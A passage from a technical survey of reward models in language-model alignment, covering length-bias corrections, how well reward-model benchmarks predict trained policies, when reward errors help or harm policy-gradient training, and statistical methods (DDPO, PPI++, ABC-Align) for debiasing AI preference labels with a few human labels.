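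The fitted curve weakened the correlation between score and length when all prompts were pooled, but strengthened it among answers to the same prompt, which are the only answers best-of-n compares. On general instructions, the average size of the pooled correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037, while the within-prompt average rose from 0.103 to 0.116. On school mathematics, the within-prompt average rose from 0.076 to 0.096.

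Pooling can produce this result when questions that call for longer answers also receive higher scores. Suppose that prompts whose answers average 100 words longer also average 1 point higher, while length has no effect on score among answers to the same prompt. If half the variance in length is between prompts, the pooled slope is 0.5 points per 100 words. Subtracting this length effect from every score makes the pooled slope zero, but each extra 100 words now lowers an answer's score by half a point relative to other answers to the same prompt.

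The effects on quality were mostly small. On general instructions, answers chosen with the fitted curve won between 48.2% and 51.2% of comparisons against those chosen by the uncorrected reward model. One reward model, from the Allen Institute for AI, lost 3.6 points of accuracy on mathematics.

Removing the direction did better for four reward models, with win rates of 51.5% to 54.4%. For the Allen model the win rate was 46.2%, the worst result for either method, although its correlation between score and length within prompts had shrunk from −0.061 to −0.011. So even the right test for length bias did not detect the loss of quality. Neither re-test measured other biases, so the loss could be due to substitution or overcorrection. The win rates were adjusted for length, but imperfectly, which could account for some of the smaller differences.

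### Assumptions about features and the cost of the tests

A developer can find substitution only among the features they list for the classification. A clean result means "no substitution within the measured panel", in Lamparth and colleagues' words. Few developers would have thought to list triple spaces between words, but in a separate audit that Lamparth and colleagues cite, the Skywork model gave higher scores to responses that had them. It also gave higher scores to responses with invented supporting details. A strong language model judged both kinds of response to be worse.

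The theory also assumes that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed. This is roughly true of length and confidence, but not of length and the number of exclamation marks, since a very short answer has no room for many. The classification also uses averages, so it would miss a policy that became overconfident on hard questions and equally underconfident on easy ones.

Deciding which features are spurious is harder. Lamparth and colleagues treat stated confidence as spurious, yet it predicted which TriviaQA answers were right. This need not contradict their definition, which compares answers to the same question, because confidence may only have distinguished easy questions from hard ones. They did not check whether more confident answers to the same question were more often right. If they were, confidence is not spurious, and the main result counts as overcorrection instead of substitution.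 The loss of accuracy is the same either way, but a developer would look for a different remedy.

Following the advice requires judging new responses by the true reward. Estimating a change in accuracy to within 5 points takes about 770 judged answers per policy. Testing one correction on two reference policies involves four trained policies and so takes about 3,100 judgements, far fewer than the million scores that a training run can need.

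Training is likely to take more resources. With four seeds, the same test needs 16 runs, and the wide interval at k = 8 suggests that even four seeds may be too few. Best-of-n selection needs no training runs, but its results apply only to the amount of selection tested. A developer who corrects several biases in turn would also have to repeat the test after each correction, because removing one bias can change how strongly the reward favours or penalises every feature correlated with it.

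## Whether reward model benchmarks predict the trained policy

Developers often choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark. Lamparth and colleagues proved that such a score can fail to predict the result of training, but it may still be a useful guide. Several research groups have tested this by training the same policy with different reward models and comparing the benchmark scores with the quality of the resulting policies.

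Testing whether a benchmark predicts the quality of the trained policy resembles trial-level validation of a surrogate endpoint in medicine, with training runs in place of trials. But medical researchers compare many treatments using one surrogate, while here each run has its own surrogate, the reward model. The benchmark is useful if reward models that score higher on it produce better policies.

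Reward model benchmarks usually report ranking accuracy, the share of test cases in which the reward model scores the preferred response above every rejected one. Random guessing would achieve 50% with one rejected response per case, or 25% with three.

### Nine policies rated by people

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. One part contains 16,038 human choices between answers from 20 language models, collected on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models. The other part has 2,555 prompts with checkable answers and 32 responses to each.

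To find out which benchmark scores predict the quality of the trained policy, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct nine times with DPO, each time using a different reward model to label the data. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The highest-scoring response became the preferred one in a pair, and another of the 16 became the rejected one. Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 votes comparing the nine policies and three unmodified models.

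The best policy had an Arena score of 1216, against 1178 for the starting model, so users would prefer its answers to the starting model's about 55% of the time. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the starting model, though within the margin of error of about 10 points. The policy trained with the largest reward model, which had 340 billion parameters, scored lowest.

Accuracy on the human choices predicted the votes best, with a correlation of 0.77. Scoring each reward model by its weaker categories, such as coding or hard prompts, rather than by its average raised the correlation to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a reward model's weakness in any category.

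Other scores compared how the reward model and the human voters ranked the 20 language models overall. These scores had close to zero correlation with the votes. A reward model can rank whole models correctly while misjudging many individual responses, and training acts on individual responses. The older benchmark RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes, but the nine reward models were chosen partly for their high RewardBench scores, which left little variation for that benchmark to explain.

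The figure of 0.77 is probably too high, because it is the best result from 12 metrics tested on the same nine policies. If 12 independent metrics had no relation to the outcome, the best of them would still show a correlation of nearly 0.6 on average. The real metrics overlap, so the inflation is smaller. The same selection effect made the winning score too high in the best-of-16 example.

### Different results for best-of-n and reinforcement learning

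In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested a newer benchmark of 1,865 prompts. The prompts cover factual accuracy, following precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. Most have one correct response and three incorrect ones.

Benchmark scores predicted the results of best-of-n selection well. The researchers used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Across seven evaluations, the quality of the chosen responses correlated with the benchmark score at 0.87.

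Malik and colleagues also trained the same model by reinforcement learning with 17 of the reward models and averaged each policy's results on nine tasks. Poor reward models produced poor policies, but reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies with similar results. They report each policy at its best checkpoint, which hides any later decline from overoptimisation and may make the reward models look more alike than they are.

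The trained policy performed much worse when it and the reward model came from different lineages. Reward models adapted from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct often failed to improve the Tulu policy, even though they tended to score higher on the benchmark than those adapted from Tulu. Among 8-billion-parameter reward models with the same combined training data, the best Llama-based one scored 72.8 and the best Tulu-based one 68.7. Llama Instruct and Tulu share a base model, so the mismatch came only from later training. The policy also did worse when the reward model was trained on different prompts than the policy was.

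Changing the benchmark would not have helped much, because scores on other benchmarks had correlations of 0.89 to 0.97 with RewardBench 2 scores across the 17 reward models. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model, instead of using that reward model itself.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Some newer reward models write out their reasons before choosing between two responses. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked in *R-Align* whether those reasons help to predict the trained policy. In their example, a user is upset about a failed presentation. The reward model correctly picks a kind response over a clinical one, but it does so because the kind response has bullet points.

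If a reward model prefers the kinder of two replies because it has bullet points, ranking accuracy counts the verdict as correct. Training on that reward model would reward bullet points, which a policy can add without being any kinder. In measurement-error terms, the reward model has a differential error that the test doesn't detect because format and quality agree in the test data.

In one study, researchers trained Qwen3-8B with two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on the three benchmarks used. The learned reward rose in both runs, but on other tests the policy trained with RRM-32B got much worse while the one trained with Qwen3-14B improved. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had reasons that did not match the reference reasons, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

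Lai and colleagues therefore defined a Fidelity Score, the share of test pairs for which both the verdict and the reasons are right. They compared it with ordinary accuracy across seven training runs, using the policy's average result on eight benchmarks as the outcome. The last two columns of the table use the published results of six of these runs, excluding RRM-32B.

| Test data | Accuracy, seven runs | Fidelity, seven runs | Accuracy, six runs | Fidelity, six runs |
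|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE preferences | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Most of the Fidelity Score's advantage over accuracy comes from one run, which used RRM-32B. That run matters because developers would very much want to avoid a reward model like this. But one failure can't establish that checking a reward model's reasons would catch the next one, and accuracy was a fairly good predictor among the other six runs.

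Gemini-3-Pro both prepared the reference reasons and judged whether other models' reasons matched them. When tested itself, it had the lowest rate of mismatched reasons, which may partly reflect agreement with its own reference reasons. A reward model's stated reasons may also differ from what determined its verdict.

### Equal accuracy with unequal results

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied accuracy in a setting where they knew the true reward. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model in turn served as the true reward, with the other nine as learned rewards, giving 90 combinations. They measured the gain in true reward from training on the learned reward, as a share of the gain from training directly on the true reward.

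Accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with this outcome for best-of-n and 0.64 for reinforcement learning. But reward models with similar accuracy often produced quite different gains.

With classical, normally distributed error, this would not happen, because accuracy would determine the reliability ratio λ. Wen and colleagues calculate the relation numerically, but it also has a simple form:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√λ)/π.

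The noisy score in the best-of-16 example, where λ = 0.5, would rank 75% of pairs correctly. Ranking 90% correctly would require a λ of about 0.90.

Not all the experimental results followed this curve. Stronger best-of-n selection caused almost no decline in the true reward when that reward came from the reward model trained on unflipped labels. When it came from one trained with 15% of labels flipped, stronger selection lowered the true reward for nearly every learned reward, including some about as accurate as those in the first case.

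One reason is that accuracy doesn't depend on where in the ranking a mistake occurs. Suppose the reference policy gives three responses, whose true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, equally often. One reward model swaps the scores of the two worst responses, and another swaps the scores of the two best.

| Responses swapped | Scores, from worst response to best | Pairs ranked correctly | Mean true reward after training, β = 0.25 |
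|---|---|---|---|
| Two worst | 1, 0, 2 | 67% | 1.96 |
| Two best | 0, 2, 1 | 67% | 1.02 |

The starting mean is 1, so training with the second reward model achieves almost nothing.

Wen and colleagues found something similar when they varied the test pairs. Accuracy predicted the outcome of reinforcement learning best when the test compared very good responses with middling ones. For best-of-n, which optimises less strongly, accuracy predicted the outcome better when the test compared middling responses with poor ones.

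Taking the test responses from the model to be trained did not consistently improve prediction. Prediction was often worse when the test prompts differed from those used to evaluate the policy. Collecting five responses per prompt instead of two helped slightly, raising the rank correlation for reinforcement learning from 0.64 to 0.67. A standard measure of calibration (the accuracy of the predicted preference probabilities) had almost no predictive value, at 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for reinforcement learning.

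### When a reward error does no harm

Accuracy also counts every mistake as harmful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that some mistakes have no effect on training and others speed it up. The analysis covers policy gradient methods, the usual algorithms for reinforcement learning with language models.

A model turns a number called a logit into a probability for each response, and raising the logit makes the response more likely. In the simplest version of their theory, each response has its own logit, which changes at the rate

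π(y) · (r̂(y) − V),

where V is the policy's current average learned reward. A response scoring above the average gains, but a rare one gains slowly because its own probability multiplies the rate. The covariance rule has no such factor, because it describes how the optimal policy changes as the KL penalty weakens. This formula describes the route that a training algorithm takes.

Shang and colleagues derive three kinds of error from this behaviour.

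| Kind of error | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A bad response scores higher than the best one | The policy may learn to give the bad response |
| Harmful | A bad response starts out more likely than the best one, and scores between the starting average and the best response's score | The policy may get stuck on the bad response for a long time |
| Benign | A response other than the best one has a wrong score below the starting average | The response usually gains no probability, so little changes |
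| Benign | The response with the wrong score is very rare at the start | Little changes if training is short enough |
| Beneficial | A mediocre response starts out more likely than the best one and gets too low a score | The policy may reach the best response sooner |

The beneficial case is the least intuitive. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1%. A mediocre response has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%. Many bad responses, each with a reward of −1, share the other 69%. The average true reward at the start is −0.44.

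If the scores are correct, the mediocre response's logit rises at 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372 and the best one's at 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014. The mediocre response comes to hold most of the probability, and the best one becomes even rarer. By then the average score is close to 0.8, so progress almost stops because the best response's small advantage is multiplied by a tiny probability.

If the reward model instead wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the average is −0.98. The best response's logit then rises at a rate of 0.020 while the mediocre one's falls at 0.006, so the policy moves directly towards the best response. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best response is rare enough at the start.

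The same effect appeared in training Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints in each answer. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for each could lead the policy to learn only the easy one. Rewarding only answers that met both constraints could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy at the start, either reward tended to work.

These results depend on the responses being different enough, because training a network on one response also changes the probability of similar ones. If the mediocre response is very similar to the best one, underrating the mediocre response can make both less likely and prevent the policy from ever reaching the best one.

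Rarity also gives only limited protection, because the guarantee weakens exponentially with training time. With an error of 1 and the simplest version of the model, one unit of training time is guaranteed to change the policy by at most one percentage point if the affected responses start with a total probability below about one in a million. For the same guarantee over two units, their starting probability must be below about one in 24 billion. These are worst-case limits, but they explain how a rare error can be harmless in a short run and still dominate the optimal policy, as in the earlier examples of overoptimisation.

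### A revised measure of accuracy

Shang and colleagues used the theory to define harm-aware accuracy. This measure counts a test case as correct if every rejected response scores below either the preferred response or the policy's average score. A misranked response that scores below the average is unlikely to gain probability, so this measure does not count the misranking as an error.

The test of harm-aware accuracy used four language models with between 1 and 3 billion parameters. Each was trained three times with each of 13 reward models, for a total of 156 runs. Another reward model supplied the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, and led to better choices of reward model. But its rank correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4, and correlations were negative in some settings. Giving less weight to test responses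 that the policy rarely produces did not consistently help.

If the preferred response is the best one available but scores below average, training will make it rarer, yet harm-aware accuracy may still count the case as correct. Scores on RewardBench 2 predicted the outcome much less well than scores on the training prompts, which agrees with the warning from Malik and colleagues about mismatched prompts.

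### Scores that are too close together

A ranking doesn't show how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows why these gaps matter for training. It defines reward variance as the variance of the learned reward among a policy's responses to the same prompt. When this variance is low, good and bad responses get almost the same score, so the policy gets little signal to learn from.

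Suppose three equally likely responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2. A reward model that scores them 0.99, 1.00 and 1.01 ranks every pair correctly, but its variance is 10,000 times smaller than that of the true reward. Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement, which is proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. In this example, the bound is about 22 times as high for the reward model as for the true reward. They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can improve the true reward more slowly than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly.

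Multiplying all the scores by 100 would fix this example, and developers commonly put different reward models on the same scale before training. Rescaling can't fix a reward model that separates good answers from terrible ones but scores all good answers alike. Its scores could have high variance on a weak policy's answers and almost none on a strong policy's. The best reward model therefore depends on the starting policy. Low variance is also one possible explanation for the lineage effect in RewardBench 2.

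Some of the variance in a learned reward may come from error, as half of it did in the best-of-16 example, so more variance is not always better. But in experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that training on a learned reward with higher variance could produce a better policy than training on the true reward.

### How much the correlations establish

The number of reward models limits how precisely any of these studies can estimate a correlation. With nine runs, a correlation of 0.9 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.59 to 0.98. Testing each reward model on more responses doesn't narrow that interval.

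*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models recognise what a particular user wants. It reports a rank correlation of 0.37 between benchmark scores and the results of reinforcement learning across six reward models. Each model's accuracy is precise to about 3 percentage points because it is measured on hundreds of response pairs. The paper cites this precision as evidence that the rankings are robust, but the correlation is still calculated from only six points.

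The intervals in the next table are approximate. They treat the reward models as independent, although many share a base model or training data, so the real uncertainty is larger. The table omits the study by Wen and colleagues because its 90 combinations come from only ten reward models.

| Study | Reward models | Use of the reward model | Source of the outcome | Correlation with accuracy | 95% interval |
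|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Human votes | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Seven benchmarks | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Lai and colleagues, HelpSteer3 | 7 | Reinforcement learning | Eight benchmarks | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Reinforcement learning | AI judge | 0.37 | −0.63 to 0.91 |

A high correlation is also easier to obtain when the reward models range from weak to strong, as they did in the best-of-16 test by Malik and colleagues. In the study by Lai and colleagues, accuracy on HelpSteer3 ranged only from 72.9% to 76.3%, which is closer to what a developer faces when choosing among good reward models.

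If reward model accuracy and policy quality are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.77, a reward model one standard deviation more accurate than another would produce the better policy about 80% of the time. With a correlation of 0.37, it would do so about 61% of the time, which is not much better than chance.

Only Frick and colleagues measured the outcome by human votes. When an AI judge measures it instead, the judge and the reward model may share errors, such as a preference for long or well-formatted answers, which would make the correlation too high. This could affect the results of Lai and colleagues. Their best policy improved from 26.5 to 60.2 on Arena-Hard, which uses an AI judge, but barely changed on the 2025 AIME mathematics problems, which have known answers, going from 67.6 to 67.2.

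The human votes cover only one starting model, trained with DPO. In DPO, the policy never searches for new responses that the reward model overrates. Frick and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning may need different qualities in a reward model.

A more precise answer would require a large experiment. For the 95% confidence interval around a measured correlation of 0.9 to stay above 0.8, researchers would need about 31 reward models and a full training run for each. With as many votes per policy as in the Chatbot Arena experiment, comparing the policies would take about 31,000 human votes, and the result would apply to only one algorithm and one starting policy.

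## Training on AI preference labels corrected by a few human labels

Lambert puts the price of an AI preference label at under one cent and a human one at a dollar or more, so 49,500 AI labels cost less than 500 human ones. But an AI judge may consistently favour a trait such as length, and adding more labels from the same judge won't average out that bias. Developers can use a few human labels to measure the judge's error, then subtract it from the training loss. The corrected loss is right on average but noisy, and a newer method keeps some of the bias to reduce the noise.

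### Why pooling keeps the bias

Suppose every pair in a preference dataset contains a long answer and a short one. People prefer the long answer 40% of the time, and the AI judge prefers it 60% of the time. If the developer pools 500 human labels with 49,500 AI labels, the long answer wins

(500 × 0.40 + 49,500 × 0.60)/50,000 = 59.8%

of comparisons. A policy trained on the pooled data learns that long answers are better. More AI labels would bring the figure closer to 60%, and the developer would need as many human labels as AI labels just to reach 50%.

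The training loss has the same problem. With n human labels and N AI labels, the expected loss on the pooled data is n/(n + N) times the loss with human labels plus N/(n + N) times the loss with AI labels. When N is much larger than n, minimising this sum is almost the same as training on the AI labels alone.

### Measuring the error and subtracting it

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to combine a small set of real measurements with many machine predictions. Their method gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about the model that makes the predictions. In the example, it works as follows:

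1. Average the AI judge's verdicts on the 49,500 pairs that have no human label. The long answer wins 60% of the time.
2. Run the AI judge on the 500 human-labelled pairs as well. Suppose it prefers the long answer in 61% of them, while people preferred it in 41%.
3. Subtract the difference. The AI judge's error is 61 − 41 = 20 points, so the corrected estimate is 60 − 20 = 40%.

The developer doesn't need to know that the error comes from length. But the 500 pairs have to be a random sample from the same distribution as the rest, or the developer has to reweight them.

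### Debiased DPO

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same subtraction to the DPO loss and call the result debiased DPO (DDPO). Write z for the human label on a pair, ẑ for the AI label, and ℓ for the ordinary DPO loss on that pair. The policy minimises

average of ℓ(ẑ) over the N AI-labelled pairs − average of w · [ℓ(ẑ) − ℓ(z)] over the n human-labelled pairs.

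The bracketed term is the change in a pair's loss when the AI label replaces the human one. Its average estimates how much the AI labels shift the overall loss.

The weight w is a density ratio, which matters when different models wrote the two sets of responses. If π_A wrote the AI-labelled responses and π_H the human-labelled ones, then

w = [π_A(y1|x)/π_H(y1|x)] · [π_A(y2|x)/π_H(y2|x)].

If the same model wrote the AI-labelled and human-labelled responses, w is always 1. A developer who borrows a public dataset of human preferences needs to calculate w, because the AI judge's errors on that dataset's responses may not be typical of its errors elsewhere. If π_A gives a certain kind of answer three times as often as π_H does, a pair of such answers gets a weight of 3 × 3 = 9. When nobody knows which model wrote the human-labelled responses, the developer has to estimate π_H.

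Xia and colleagues prove a bound on how much true reward DDPO can lose compared with the best policy. One term in the bound shrinks as 1/√N and another as √(ν/n), where ν is the rate at which the AI judge and people disagree. A third term depends on the error in the ratio w and disappears when the developer knows w. The bound is proportional to 1/β, so a weaker KL penalty makes all three terms larger.

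Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, use the same correction to train image generators. They show that it is equivalent to ordinary training with altered labels. A pair without a human label keeps its AI label, and a pair with one gets

ẑ + ((n + N)/n) · (z − ẑ).

With 500 human labels and 49,500 other pairs, the multiplier is 100. Suppose the AI judge gives a 70% chance that the long answer is better. If the person chose the short answer, the altered label is 0.7 − 70 = −69.3. If the person chose the long one, it is 0.7 + 30 = 30.7. Neither is a valid probability, but the average over all pairs is still correct. Pham and colleagues also stress that the AI judge must not be trained on the human labels used for the correction. Otherwise it would make fewer mistakes on those pairs than on others, and the correction would be too small.

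The second method from Xia and colleagues, debiased identity preference optimisation (DIPO), doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model. Like the doubly robust method of Xu and colleagues, it maximises the probability that people prefer the policy's response to the reference policy's, and the lasting harm from errors in the judge and in the density ratio depends only on the product of those errors. During training, the AI judge compares fresh responses from the two policies. DIPO estimates the judge's error from the human-labelled pairs, which it reweights as the policy changes.

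### Tests on reviews, summaries and dialogue

Xia and colleagues tested DDPO on three tasks: continuing film reviews in a positive tone, summarising forum posts and answering single questions. The policies had 125 million parameters for the reviews and 1.5 billion for the other two tasks. They flipped 40% of the labels in a preference dataset at random to simulate a poor AI judge, then restored the original labels for 20% of the pairs to simulate scarce human labels.

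The table gives win rates. For reviews, a sentiment classifier compared each policy's text with the starting model's. For the other tasks, an AI judge compared each policy's responses with those in the dataset.

| Task | Starting model | Pooled labels | DDPO | Original labels for every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | – | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 47.8% | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
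| Dialogue | 44.0% | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, labels from a weak AI judge | 48.3% | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

With flipped labels, DDPO closed 77% to 92% of the gap between training on pooled labels and training on all the original labels. The summary and dialogue figures are for nearly deterministic sampling. With more random sampling, DDPO slightly outscored the policy trained on all the original labels, so differences of a point or two are probably noise.

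Random label flips imitate a biased judge poorly, because they mainly weaken the optimisation instead of favouring length or flattery. A smaller β or the robust DPO loss might have fixed much of the damage from the pooled labels, but the comparison included neither.

The last row uses a more realistic setup, in which Qwen3-1.7B was the AI judge and the much larger Qwen3-30B stood in for people. The two models agreed on 62% of pairs, and DDPO closed 60% of the gap. Because Qwen3-30B also judged the final answers, this is evidence that DDPO can recover one model's preferences from another's labels. It is only indirect evidence that DDPO can recover people's preferences.

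DIPO had weaker results. On summaries with flipped labels, its win rate was 71.7%, compared with 66.2% for training on pooled labels and 85.3% for training on a full set of original labels. Adding a second term based only on the trusted labels raised DIPO's win rate to 77.6%. But that term also increased the total weight on preferences relative to the KL penalty, which could explain part of the gain.

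Xia and colleagues never trained a policy on the trusted 20% of labels alone. Their experiments therefore show that correcting the AI labels is better than using them uncorrected, but not whether it is better than discarding them.

### The noise that AI labels can't remove

The earlier calculation can be rearranged:

60 − (61 − 41) = 41 + (60 − 61).

The corrected estimate is 40%, one point below the human average of 41%, because the AI judge preferred the long answer slightly more often in the 500 human-labelled pairs than in the other pairs. The AI labels adjust only for how typical the human-labelled pairs are. They can remove the part of the sampling variance that the AI judge's verdicts predict. The remaining variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of human-labelled pairs, and adding more AI labels doesn't reduce it.

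*PPI++* (2023) points out that the original correction can be worse than using the human labels alone when the predictions are poor. It therefore gives the adjustment a weight λ:

human average + λ · (AI average on the other pairs − AI average on the human-labelled pairs).

Setting λ to 0 ignores the AI judge, and setting it to 1 gives the full correction. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ. The table shows the standard error of the estimated 40%, in percentage points, for different rates of disagreement between the AI judge and people.

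| Disagreement | Human labels alone | Full correction | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 28% | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 38% | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.1 |

At a rate of 38%, about that of the two Qwen judges, the full correction is noisier than using the human labels alone. Even at 22%, the 49,500 AI labels add only as much as a little over 300 extra human labels would.

### Keeping some of the bias

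Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, prove that the same limit applies to training. They study the gradient, the quantity that sets the direction and size of each training update. As long as the corrected gradient stays unbiased, its variance cannot fall below a constant divided by n, except in the special case where the AI-label gradients perfectly predict the variation in the human-label ones. Their method, ABC-Align, gives up the requirement of no bias. It combines three gradients:

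g = a · g_H + b · g_A + (1 − a − b) · g_HA,

where g_H comes from the human-labelled pairs with their human labels, g_HA from the same pairs with AI labels, and g_A from the other pairs with AI labels. Setting a = 1 gives an unbiased correction, with b in the role of λ. Setting a = 0 and b = 1 trains on AI labels only.

Two quantities determine the best choice of a:

- B is the size of the AI judge's bias, measured as the distance between the average gradient with AI labels and the average gradient with human labels.
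- S is the variance of the gradient from a single human label that the AI-label gradient can't predict. In symbols, S = σ² − C²/σ_f², where σ² and σ_f² are the variances of the human-label and AI-label gradients and C is their covariance.

With unlimited AI labels and the best b for each a, the mean squared error of the gradient is

(1 − a)² · B² + a² · S/n.

The first term is the bias that remains and the second is the noise from the human labels. The sum is smallest at

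a* = B²/(B² + S/n),

where it equals a* · S/n. The formula resembles the reliability ratio: human labels get more weight when the AI judge's bias is large compared with the noise in the human labels.

With B = 0.1, S = 1 and n = 100, both B² and S/n are 0.01, so a* = 0.5. The squared error halves from 0.010 to 0.005. The table shows how this changes with n.

| Human labels (n) | a* | Error with no bias (a = 1) | Error with AI labels only (a = 0) | Error at a* |
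|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.1000 | 0.0100 | 0.0091 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0050 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.0010 | 0.0100 | 0.0009 |

The error at a* is at least half the smaller of the errors from trusting the AI judge and from correcting it fully. So the mixture can at best halve the error for a developer who already knows which of those is better, and it mainly helps developers who don't know.

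In practice B and S are unknown, so the method has to learn the weights during training. To estimate B, it splits the human-labelled batch in half and computes the difference between the AI-label and human-label gradients in each half. Each difference contains both bias and noise, but the noise is independent between the halves, so the product of the two differences averages to B².

Here n is the number of human-labelled pairs in each batch, and the squared error is for a single update. Over many updates, bias and noise can add up differently. Suppose the gradient stays the same for 100 updates, with a = 0.5 and the values above. The remaining bias of 0.05 pushes the policy in the same direction every time and adds up to 5. If each batch has new human labels, the noise partly cancels and adds up to only about 0.5. The unbiased correction would accumulate noise of about 1 but no bias, so its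 total error would be far smaller.

If the developer instead reuses the same 100 human labels at every update, their noise also pushes in the same direction every time. The total error is about 7 with a = 0.5 and 10 without bias, so accepting some bias halves the squared error. The argument for ABC-Align is therefore strongest when a developer makes many passes over a small set of human labels. Frankel and colleagues acknowledge that some bias persists and describe a variant that gradually removes it during training.

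### Results for reward models, DPO and reinforcement learning

Frankel and colleagues compared ABC-Align with training on trusted labels only, training on pooled labels, and PP-SSL, an unbiased method that tunes λ during training. The trusted labels were each dataset's original labels.

The reward model experiments used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, training only its final layer on a public dataset of 80,000 preference pairs. The hardest setting kept 1% of the trusted labels and flipped 20% of the others at random. The reward model trained with ABC-Align ranked 77% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 70% for PP-SSL and 64% for training on the trusted labels alone.

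They also used smaller reward models as AI judges. The best of these tended to disagree with the trusted labels over verbosity and formatting, which is closer to the bias the method is meant to handle. The next table gives accuracy with 5% trusted labels.

| Source of the AI labels | Agreement with trusted labels | Trusted labels only | Pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
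| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained final layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

In the last row, ABC-Align did 5 points better than trusted labels alone. This is puzzling, because labels that agree with the trusted ones only half the time contain no information about preferences, so a* should be close to 1 and ABC-Align should do no better. Perhaps mixing in uninformative labels reduced the reward model's overfitting to its small trusted set. If so, some of the gain in the other rows may have the same cause. ABC-Align also did better with the Qwen judge than with the more accurate Llama judge, but the figures have no margins of error, so this difference could be due to chance.

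A test with fixed weights helps separate the benefit of accepting bias from the benefit of good tuning. The best fixed unbiased weight gave about 67% accuracy, and the best fixed mixture with bias about 69%. With automatic tuning, ABC-Align reached 68% and PP-SSL 64%, so most of ABC-Align's lead in this test came from PP-SSL's poor tuning. All these accuracies are lower than those in the hardest setting of the main experiment, even though the labels were better, so the two sets of runs are probably not directly comparable.

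Frankel and colleagues tested DPO by training every parameter of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on about 60,000 pairs, with 10% of the untrusted labels flipped. With 5% trusted labels, ABC-Align reached 72% accuracy on held-out pairs, against 69% for PP-SSL, 67% for pooled labels and 64% for trusted labels alone. Training on trusted labels alone reached only 68% even when they made up 30% of the labels. Accuracy here is the share of held-out pairs in which the policy's log-ratio favours the preferred response, so it doesn't measure the quality of the policy's own responses.

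The reinforcement learning experiment did measure that. It trained policies on school mathematics using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which rewards each response by comparing it with other responses to the same prompt. A program checked the answers to a small share of the prompts, and a noisy reward model scored the answers to the rest. With 5% of prompts checked, the policy trained with ABC-Align solved 72.1% of new problems at the first attempt, and with 30% checked it solved 75.2%. PP-SSL was 1.5 to 2 points behind. The experiment involved no human judgement, so the result supports using the method to combine accurate and noisy rewards but does not show how the method would handle people's preferences.

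### When cheap labels can save many expert ones

Prediction-powered methods assume nothing about the AI judge, which limits how much they can gain from it. *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (Zhu, De Souza and colleagues, 2025) sets out conditions under which cheap labels can greatly reduce the number of expert labels needed. It illustrates them with an experienced doctor, whose advice is scarce, and a student doctor, whose advice is plentiful:

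1. The student gives two patients the same advice exactly when the experienced doctor would also treat those two alike.
2. Any mix of advice that the experienced doctor gives to some patient is one that the student gives to some patient, though perhaps the wrong one.
3. A small number of quantities, D, is enough to describe all the advice.
4. If the student's advice to two patients is nearly the same, the experienced doctor's advice to them doesn't differ sharply.

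The student can be wrong about every patient and still meet these conditions. In the example, two patients have morning headaches. The student blames stress and prescribes painkillers, while the experienced doctor suspects something serious and orders a blood test. Since the student and the doctor both group these patients together, a developer only has to learn which advice should replace the student's for that group.

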